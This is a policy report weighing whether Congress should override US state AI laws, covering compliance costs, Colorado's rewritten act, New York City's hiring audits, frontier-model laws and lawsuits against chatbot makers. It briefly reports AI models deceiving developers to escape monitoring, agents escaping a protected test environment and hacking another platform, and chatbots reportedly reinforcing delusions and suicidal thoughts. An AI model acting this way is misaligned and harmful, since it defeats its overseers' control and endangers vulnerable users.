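State rules can duplicate each other, differ in strictness while remaining compatible, or conflict. Suppose the homework-chatbot company operates in ten states. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

- Building and documenting safeguards that satisfy one state costs $100,000.
- Filing papers costs $2,000 per state.
- An independent audit costs $50,000.
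- If two states' rules conflict, each extra version of the product costs $40,000, because the company can reuse some of its work.

| How the ten states' rules compare | Cost under state rules | Cost under one equally strict national rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are the same | $120,000 | $102,000 | $18,000 |
| One state also requires an audit | $170,000 | $152,000 | $18,000 |
| Each state requires a different, incompatible version | $480,000 | $102,000 | $378,000 |

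When one state's rule is stricter than the others but compatible with them, the company can follow it everywhere, at close to the cost of meeting that rule alone. When the rules conflict, each state adds to the cost. The $480,000 would be 24% of revenue for a company that takes in $2 million a year, and about 0.05% for one that takes in $1 billion. Each extra state costs $42,000, so the smaller company would probably leave any state where it earns less than that, and children in thinly populated states would lose the product first.

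The row with the audit also shows how people can exaggerate the savings from uniformity. If Congress wrote a national rule without the audit, the company would save another $50,000, but that saving would come from removing a safeguard. The strict state could save the company the same amount by repealing its own law.

Most of the documented differences between state AI laws look compatible. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised. Illinois is stricter because it adds an audit, but a developer can meet that requirement and still obey the other two states' laws. Chatbot laws vary more. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, some states require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI, and others require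 one every hour for minors. A company could obey both rules by reminding minors every hour and everyone else every three hours.

Compatible rules can still add to costs when they require different kinds of work. Fortune gives the example of a hiring tool that needs four years of records and bias testing in California, and an independent audit with separate notices in New York City. An employer can do all of this, but keeping records does not replace an audit, so following both laws costs more than following either one. Differing definitions also add work, because a company that wants to adopt the broadest state definition of a "consequential decision" has to work out which one that is.

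Contradictory state rules would do more damage if they governed models than if they governed use. A company that deploys a model can often change a setting for users in one state. But if one state required a developer to train its models to refuse certain medical questions and another prohibited those refusals, the developer might have to maintain and test two models, or leave one of the states.

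### How many of the bills become binding rules

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills. Crenshaw and Richards mention more than 1,100 in 2025, and *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobbying group Engine, counts more than 1,500 in 45 states this year. Far fewer become law. Fortune counts at least 145 enacted out of more than 1,200 introduced in 2025, or about 12%. MultiState counts only 26 laws from that year that placed mandates on private companies, roughly 2% of the bills.

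The pattern was similar in 2024, when 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Twenty-two states acted against AI-made sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented, and 17 dealt with political advertising. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, which cost companies nothing.

A company that operates nationally has to pay someone to follow state bills, including those that fail. But the savings from one national rule depend mostly on how often state laws conflict, which even a count of enacted laws can't measure.

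### What the published cost estimates measure

The most widely quoted estimates concern Colorado's 2024 act. Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank, warned that the act would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The institute got this figure from an economic model in which it assumed, without measuring, that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries. Its estimates of job losses for developers and the wider technology sector range from 328 to 30,359, depending on how it applied research on venture capital after Europe's 2018 privacy law.

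Crenshaw and Richards then extended the Colorado study to the whole country. They say the institute "projects" the 1% decline, and calculate that a decline of that size could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs nationally. They also estimate that applying Colorado's requirements everywhere would eliminate 92,000 jobs. Since those requirements would then be a uniform national rule, the second estimate is an argument against a strict rule and doesn't measure how many jobs are lost because state rules differ.

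The App Association (2025) cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That study was about the EU's planned AI law, which applies the same rules in every member country, so the figure doesn't measure what a single national rule would save.

The method behind California's estimate is better documented. California Department of Finance (2024) put the first-year cost of the privacy agency's proposed rules at $3.5 billion for 52,326 businesses, with $1.0 billion a year after that. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, shows how the state's economists calculated such costs. For a risk assessment, they asked people in the industry how long the work would take, settled on 120 hours, and multiplied by a blended wage of $56.40 to get $6,768 per business. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed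 that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.0 billion of the first-year total, and risk assessments and automated decisions together for about $1.0 billion, so most of the total is not the cost of regulating AI.

Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the official hours are too low. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and two gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours for a first risk assessment. This is a quick plausibility check at best, since no company reported spending those hours. He also estimates that the automated-decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. The official yearly figures he quotes add up to only about $3 billion, so he seems to have made a mistake or counted costs from well beyond the ten years.

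He is right that such estimates are unreliable. He cites a 2018 federal audit that found one agency had understated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million, while another had overstated one by more than 12 million hours. California's estimate of the benefits deserves the same suspicion. The state claims $282 billion in benefits over ten years and says the only benefit it quantified is a reduction in cybercrime.

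In May 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its proposed rules to require less of businesses, without any help from Congress. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), this cut the estimated ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

None of these studies isolates the cost of differences between state rules. A useful study would survey companies that already comply in nine states about what they had to spend to enter a tenth. The Chamber reports that 65% of small businesses worry about conflicting state and local laws, and that a third say they would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. But these are owners' worries and predictions about their own behaviour, and the Chamber campaigns for preemption.

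### Products that companies kept out of a state

The clearest example of a company withdrawing a product involves AI therapy, which Illinois banned in 2025 with fines of up to $10,000. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported that the therapy app Ash then blocked users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. Earkick, a rival whose chatbot looks like a panda, stayed because its chief executive found the law "very muddy". It stopped calling the chatbot a counsellor and began calling it a "chatbot for self care".

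Ash's departure was a loss for anyone in Illinois who found it helpful. Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist who led a trial of a therapy chatbot with promising early results, objected that the state offered no clear way to prove that an app was safe and effective. But the law was meant to remove products like Ash, and a national ban would have removed it from all fifty states. A national rule would have helped Ash only if Congress had made it more lenient than Illinois's law.

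The case also shows that a small company can treat users in one state differently from users elsewhere. Neither Thierer nor Lehane names a frontier model that a developer has kept out of a state because of a rule on AI models.

### When Congress overrode states before

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, including aviation, nuclear power and genetically modified food. When Congress preempted state law, it usually had one of three aims: preventing conflicting rules from breaking up a national industry, restraining a single state whose rule might spread, or using federal expertise. It nearly always replaced the state laws with a federal rule. The Constitution partly requires this, because Congress can't forbid states to legislate without also regulating private companies or people.

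Differences between state laws were not usually enough to justify preemption. The industry also had to be national, and its economies of scale had to be worth more than local choice. In the 1960s, carmakers began asking for national emissions standards only after New York and Pennsylvania considered following California. Congress overrode the states' rules in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep its own, and carmakers adapted to two standards.

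Under the study's test for a single state that goes its own way, the state's rule must be unusual and seriously flawed, and it must have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law on labelling genetically modified food met this test. Most experts thought the food posed no additional risk, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker national standard that replaced it.

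In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that no state was about to set national policy "across the AI stack", from the development of models to their use. That is still true. Colorado was the state they considered most likely to do so, but it has since repealed the act that led them to think so.

The finding no longer fits frontier models, however. Lehane and Davis Wright Tremaine both say that California, New York and Illinois are creating or have created a de facto national standard, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. This differs from Vermont's case because three large states agree with each other, and OpenAI, one of the companies they regulate, endorsed the Illinois bill. The study's reasons for restraining a rogue state therefore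 don't apply, although its argument about federal expertise still does.

The study also warns that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. A company that wants a national rule so it can move faster might instead have to wait for the regulator. Critics have accused both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA of slowing innovation far more than safety required.

### What courts can do without Congress

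Courts can already strike down some state laws that burden the national market. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges have long inferred that states may not interfere with it too much, even when Congress has done nothing. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses equally if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

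In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs confined in cruel conditions, wherever the farm was. The producers said they would have to spend billions of dollars to rearrange an integrated national industry, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. The state replied that its law treated farmers in and outside California alike. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the producers by five votes to four, refusing to strike down a nondiscriminatory law merely because it had large effects in other states.

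*Ross* left the *Pike* test in place but shows how hard it is to win with it. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Chief Justice Roberts and three other justices thought the producers had described a substantial burden and would have sent the case back to the lower court. Justice Barrett agreed that the burden was substantial but voted against the producers because she didn't believe judges could weigh economic costs against a state's moral objection to cruelty.

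A state that allows a model's sale only if the developer has tested it is in much the same position as California with its pork law. Even if the developer works elsewhere, the state is regulating a sale within its own borders. A state would have a weaker legal case if it tried to control transactions that took place entirely outside its borders. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, an industry memo, cites a 2025 ruling in which the Eighth Circuit struck down Minnesota's attempt to control the price of drugs that manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside the state. The memo concedes that the law is less clear for cases between these extremes, which probably include many AI laws.

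xAI's April 2026 lawsuit against Colorado might have provided an answer. As Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* explains, the company argued that the 2024 act reached development and deployment that took place wholly outside the state. xAI has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado. Colorado replaced the act first, so developers still don't know whether the argument would work.

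Congress can go further than the courts in overriding state laws. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which sounds like *Pike*. But Just Security points out that *Pike* requires a court to consider a law's local benefits, and the framework mentions only burdens. The framework also counts burdens on AI rather than on interstate commerce. A chatbot law that saved children's lives could therefore survive a *Pike* challenge and still be displaced under the framework.

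### Whether the savings justify a national rule

#### Model rules

There is a good case for one national rule for frontier models, but lower compliance costs are a small part of it. The main state laws are nearly the same, and they put their heaviest duties on a few companies with large legal departments. A national rule as strict as Illinois's would mostly save those companies some duplicate reports. Start-ups that license a model don't file those reports, so they would save little directly.

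Federal expertise is a better reason for a national rule, provided that Congress pays for the testing and requires developers to cooperate with it. The risk that state laws will later conflict is another, since a developer can't cheaply train a different model for each state. Congress doesn't need to wait for a conflict, but no emergency justifies overriding the state laws before a national rule is ready.

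#### Use rules

A single national rule on AI use could save small companies more money than one on AI models, because far more of them have to follow use rules and the fixed costs of compliance are high for their size. But most of the documented differences between state use rules are compatible, so a company can comply with them all at once, and it can often adjust its product for one state. The evidence doesn't support overriding state use rules in general.

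A less drastic remedy would be to standardise the paperwork. Thierer suggests that federal standards bodies could develop common definitions for the state rules that Congress leaves in place. States could also agree to accept the same audit report or incident form, so that the homework company could prepare it once and send it to ten regulators. If two states' use rules conflicted, and separate versions of the product were impractical, Congress could override only the conflicting duties.

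## What state experiments teach and what displacing them would cost

A national override saves companies money partly by stopping states from trying different rules, but the country then loses whatever it would have learned from those rules. Justice Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of state AI laws still rely on this idea. So far, lawmakers have learned a fair amount from these laws about drafting, but very little about whether the rules work.

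### What a law needs in order to teach anything

Suppose Ohio requires homework chatbots to alert parents when a child threatens self-harm, and Indiana doesn't. For this difference to serve as a policy experiment, someone has to record what happens to children in both states, starting before Ohio's law takes effect, and a legislature has to copy or drop the law because of the results.

Lawmakers can learn a little from a law that never takes effect, such as whether its definitions cover the right companies. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the law protects anyone.

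### Colorado's law changed before it began

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, the first broad state law on AI, in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' effects every year.

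xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) collects the doubts state officials had about the act from the start. Polis signed it with "reservations" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. Four weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's own sponsor announced they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser joined members of Congress in asking the legislature for a delay until January 2027. Legislators couldn't agree on amendments and moved the starting date only from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. By then Weiser, who would have to enforce the act and defend it in court, had called it "really problematic".

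xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the act would force it to change the answers of Grok, its chatbot, to suit the state's views on race, and that key terms were too vague. It also objected that the act reached conduct outside Colorado. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24 with an equal-protection argument. In its view, the act made companies prevent even unintentional disparities between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's complaint doesn't mention effects on other states. The federal government therefore attacked the act as discriminatory, and left the argument about the national market to xAI.

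Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement, with Colorado's agreement. LawFuel reports that the legislature then passed a replacement, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on May 14.

#### What the replacement dropped and kept

Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, report that the legislature removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the yearly assessments. Under the new act, a company has to notify people before it uses software that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties,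 and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

Colorado's most useful change for a national drafter concerns general-purpose models. xAI argued that Grok counted as high-risk under the 2024 act because customers could use it to screen job applicants or process mortgages. If so, the developer of a general model owed duties of care because of uses its customers had chosen. Under the replacement, Marmor and colleagues explain, a developer owes documentation only if it marketed or contracted its product for such decisions. Colorado's original rule on use also affected models, and the revision brought the state close to the split between model rules and use rules.

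#### A costly error or a correction that stayed local?

Colorado arguably made an expensive mistake, because companies spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* records a fear in the industry that technology companies would avoid the state. Nobody has measured how much companies spent or whether any left. On the other side of the debate, the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the rewrite of the law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

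On the other reading, Colorado tried an ambitious law, found its faults and fixed them before they affected anyone elsewhere. The bill's sponsors took this view. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senator James Coleman described the bill as the product of years of work on a framework that businesses could reasonably follow. Lawmakers in other states have also backed away from broad laws on AI bias, according to ABC News. If Congress had passed the 2024 act nationwide, both chambers and the president would have had to approve any repair.

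The second reading fits the evidence better, because the officials' doubts began on the day Polis signed the act, long before any federal pressure. But the pressure probably affected the timing. When xAI sued, nobody had introduced an amending bill in that year's session, and Polis signed the replacement five weeks later. Lobbying, litigation and worry about costs persuaded legislators to replace the act. They had no results to judge it by, because it had never applied to anybody. Colorado therefore never learned whether yearly assessments reduce discrimination.

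The replacement may not produce results soon either. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the April court order also covers any replacement act, and it bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI had not made that request by mid-November, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) put xAI's deadline at June 11, but the order's wording better supports a deadline 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules for the new act. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing on those rules for October 26, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Companies could therefore be required to send the notices for months while the state can't punish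 those that don't.

### New York City's hiring law and the missing audits

Researchers have studied New York City's law on hiring tools. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use a covered tool to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, which is fewer than 5% of the employers in each case. These figures don't show the compliance rate, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool because a manager makes the final decision. An outsider can't tell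 which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found that the law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so employers, software vendors and auditors settled those questions among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they help explain the empty websites.

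In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The city had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. Few complaints were likely anyway, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

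None of this work measured whether audited tools became fairer, which would have been hard with so few public audits. The employers who published audits were also unlikely to be typical, since a company with an embarrassing result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

New York City's failure shows that most employers can ignore a law at little risk if they decide whether they are covered and the regulator waits for complaints. A national law with the same flaws would have failed in every state at once. Colorado's new act applies more broadly, covering any output that affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. A researcher could usefully repeat the New York website search in Denver next year.

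### Frontier duties spread before anyone had results

Rules for frontier models are the best example of states copying one another. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and California passed the narrower SB 53 in 2025. Later versions in other states kept most of its structure.

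| Step | What it added | What it changed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Public safety frameworks, release reports and incident reports | The vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Faster incident reports, and filings about a developer's ownership | Little of substance |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Regular independent audits of large developers | Little of substance |
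| House discussion draft (June 2026) | Audits every six months by federally licensed auditors | New York's and Illinois's faster reports and ownership filings |

The federal draft was stricter than the state laws in some respects. Its auditors would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, while Illinois's audits focus on whether developers follow their own policies. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft also counted some incidents that had not yet hurt anyone. But it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws cover, and it exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Its three-year ban on state laws about model development would have displaced the statutes the draft borrowed from.

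Each version made the next one politically easier. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed. It passed with nearly unanimous support. Virginia considered licensing auditors itself, then enacted a bill to study the idea, and the House draft contained a full licensing system.

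States copied the text of these laws before there were any results to learn from. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. Illinois's legislators voted about five months after SB 53 took effect, when no published study had found that it made any model safer. From January 2027, California's emergency office has to publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that developers report. These summaries would give Congress an idea of how often such incidents happen and how serious they are, though they can't prove that reporting prevents accidents. A law that ended California's reporting now, before a federal system was running, would cut off this record just as it was starting.

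### Bills that failed or shrank in Utah and Tennessee

Some states never got to try their proposals. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have given large developers mostly the same duties as SB 53. A less familiar requirement was a child-protection plan for any large developer's chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

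In a letter on February 12, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had backed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Most bills die, so the letter may not have been the only cause, but the sequence suggests it mattered. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. In September Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026). Cox wanted Congress to set the national framework.

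In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager, also a Republican, promoted SB 2171 at a March 24 hearing as a way to protect children by regulating both frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the part on frontier models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention and reports that frontier bills in Nebraska and Florida also stalled or shrank. In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money.

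The administration achieved this without a statute or a court ruling. By mid-June it had given no sign of withholding money from any state over AI, so the threat seems to have been enough. Chatbot bills to protect children kept advancing, partly because the president's order on state AI laws exempts child safety. The order therefore influenced which ideas states tried as well as how many.

The loss of the Utah and Tennessee frontier rules probably took little direct protection away from the public. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which people in Utah can read. The greater loss was the provisions California's law lacked, such as Utah's child-protection plan. Nobody will find out whether such a plan would have led developers to make their chatbots safer or only to produce more documentation.

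### What happened when Washington exempted some banks from state law

The harm from displacing state AI laws is hard to measure because Congress hasn't displaced them. Mortgage lending offers better evidence. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted some lenders from state law but not their competitors, so economists could compare the two groups.

North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and Georgia, New York and others followed. These laws restricted harmful features of high-cost loans, such as heavy penalties for paying early. Early studies of the North Carolina law disagreed about its side effects. Quercia, Stegman and Davis found fewer loans with abusive terms and no general loss of credit, while Elliehausen and Staten found a drop in high-cost lending to poorer borrowers. Whichever finding was right, states had passed a law, measured its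 effects and copied it, and they have not yet done all of that with AI.

In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, declared that most of these state laws no longer applied to those banks or their subsidiaries. It substituted a short standard of its own, which barred a bank from making a loan by relying mainly on what it would recover from foreclosure, without regard to whether the borrower could repay.

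In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), Di Maggio and Kermani used this rule to study the effects of easier credit. They compared counties where national banks had a large share of the mortgage market in 2003 with counties where those banks had a small share. A gap between the two groups could have had many causes, so they also checked whether it widened more in states with predatory-lending laws, where the exemption made a difference, than in states without them.

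An early version of the paper estimated about 11% more lending a year in the counties where national banks were strongest than in those where they were weakest. The published paper estimates that each 10% increase in lending raised house-price growth by 3.3% and employment in local services by 2.2%. House prices and employment then fell sharply in the same places. Missed payments fell at first and rose after the boom ended.

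In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), Ding, Quercia, Reid and White compared individual loans from exempt and non-exempt lenders before and after the rule. In states with strong laws, the risk of default rose more on the exempt lenders' loans.

#### Objections to the bank evidence

The Comptroller's office replied to its critics that national banks had made a minority of the riskiest loans, and that many of the worst came from lenders the states could still regulate. This is a good reason not to blame the 2004 rule for the whole mortgage crisis, but it doesn't rebut the studies' estimates of how much worse things became where the exemption applied.

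The comparison itself also has problems. Several large banks swapped state charters for national ones around this time, so the exempt group was partly self-selected. Di Maggio and Kermani reduced this problem by using market shares from before the rule. Lenders still bound by state law may also have loosened their standards to compete, and some states gave their own banks a matching exemption. Both would shrink the measured gap, which suggests the studies understate the effect.

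Drawing conclusions about AI is a more serious difficulty. The extra credit created jobs and let some people buy homes, at least for a few years, so the exemption did good as well as harm. Harm from AI is also harder to count than mortgage defaults, because unfair treatment by a hiring tool or bad advice from a chatbot often leaves no record. The studies don't show how much harm an AI override would do, but they suggest that harm can appear years after the benefits, when early reviewers might already have judged the override a success.

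They also cover only one kind of displacement, in which a brief federal standard replaced detailed state rules. A national AI law that copied Illinois's audits would be quite different, while a ban on state AI laws with a few reporting duties attached would be much closer to the 2004 rule. Congress narrowed the banks' exemption in 2010 by ending it for their subsidiaries, after the foreclosures had happened.

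### When one state's rule reaches everyone

Brandeis assumed that a state's experiment would not put the rest of the country at risk. Critics of state AI laws object that this can't hold for a rule on models, because a large state's rule can end up governing people who have no vote there.

This is largely right about model rules, and it weakens the argument for state experiments in another way. When a developer follows California's rule everywhere, researchers can't measure the rule's effect by comparing California with Ohio. They could compare models from before and after the rule, or developers just above and below its thresholds, but there are only a few such companies and their models change every few months for other reasons. A national rule would leave researchers in much the same position, so displacing state model rules would destroy few useful comparisons between states.

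How much this should worry people in Ohio depends on what the rule requires. The current frontier laws require paperwork that places little burden on Ohioans. The case for overriding a state would be much stronger if its law made developers train their models to withhold useful answers from people everywhere.

Use rules are different because a deployer can usually follow them in one state without changing what it does in others. An employer can post an audit for jobs in New York City but not for jobs in Chicago, which lets researchers compare the two cities. Some use rules reach further. On xAI's reading, Colorado's 2024 act could cover a lender in Nevada because one applicant lived in Denver. The act's replacement still protects Colorado residents, and also protects nonresidents who apply for something in Colorado. But states have long regulated companies that do business with their residents,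 and a notice to one applicant in Denver doesn't affect the lender's customers in Reno.

States mainly contribute new ideas to model rules, as when Illinois added audits to a structure that California had built. The House draft appeared only after the Illinois legislature had passed the audit requirement, though Congress could have thought of audits by itself. A federal ceiling on state rules would stop such additions unless Congress provided another source for them. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department write rules to carry out the frontier duties. It would also have had a federal office recommend changes to key definitions each year, starting by 2028. Even with these provisions, only Congress could have added an entirely new duty.

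## Whether people harmed by AI could still sue

Lawsuits also create new duties for AI companies, without new legislation. A growing number of people are suing under state law that mostly predates the technology, and they say that a chatbot harmed them or contributed to a relative's death. Because Congress has passed no law on AI models, the companies can't yet argue that a federal AI rule blocks these claims. A carelessly worded national law could give them that argument while the main cases are still at an early stage.

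### The claims against AI companies

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a companion-chatbot app. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, claiming among other things that the app's design was defective and that users had received no adequate warning.

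The defendants argued that the right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims that alleged a fault in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed, and she declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. Developers that license models to other companies are in a similar position to Google.

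Judge Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and no jury tested them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had settled four more cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms weren't available. Other judges may find Conway's 2025 ruling persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

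The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, and the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. Their claims include negligence and strict products liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The family says OpenAI had technology for blocking users who sought copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

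OpenAI blames Adam's death on misuse of ChatGPT, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The company says its terms prohibited use by people under 18 and conversations about self-harm. It also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times.

A February 2026 order put *Raine* and similar cases before one San Francisco judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and lists the main allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In August, the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Around the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) said the families were still finding out whether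 the law can hold the company responsible.

Most of these plaintiffs are not suing over harm to children. The lawyers discussed eight of the cases in their request to combine them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors. A national law that preserved state claims only where they protect children could therefore block the other six.

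Later suits rely on other legal theories. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Because these claims concern what the company told the public, the states may not have to prove what caused a particular death. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is much closer to a rule about how a company develops its models.

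In November, four nonprofit groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with AI agents that escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform. If the groups won a broad order about how these companies test or release models, one state judge would in effect be setting model rules for the country. That possibility is a better argument for preemption than anything in *Raine*, where the family wants compensation for one death.

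Plaintiffs face serious obstacles even without preemption. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is hard when the person had other troubles. In Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, defence lawyers cite a New York federal court that dismissed claims about addictive platform design because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. AI companies also argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use one for therapy. Just Security objects that the industry opposes new AI statutes by saying existing law is good enough, then argues in court that it doesn't apply. That is a fair complaint about the industry as a whole, although a defendant is entitled to any defence the law allows.

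### A three-step test for a federal defence

The device and pesticide rulings suggest how a court would decide whether a national AI law blocks a claim:

1. Has the federal government imposed a binding requirement that is specific to this model?
2. Does the preemption clause cover the duties that juries enforce, as well as statutes and regulations?
3. Would the plaintiff's claim require the company to do something different from the federal requirement, or additional to it?

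If the answer to all three is yes, the claim fails.

Suppose a child harms himself after talking with the homework chatbot, his family sues the developer for not training the model to end such conversations, and Congress has already barred state requirements for model safety that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. "Requirements" usually includes tort duties, so the answer to the second question is yes. The law firm Dechert points out that the Supreme Court listed similar clauses for non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and food in its June pesticide ruling. Companies would surely ask courts to read a similar AI clause the same way.

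#### Voluntary commitments

If the developer has only promised the government that it will test its models, federal law doesn't require the tests, so the defence fails at the first step and the family can sue. The government's failure to regulate doesn't help the developer much either. In 2002 the Supreme Court let a lawsuit over an unguarded boat propeller continue even though the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them.

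A company's voluntary promise can even help the plaintiff. The attorneys general use OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that its public image was misleading.

#### A published safety plan

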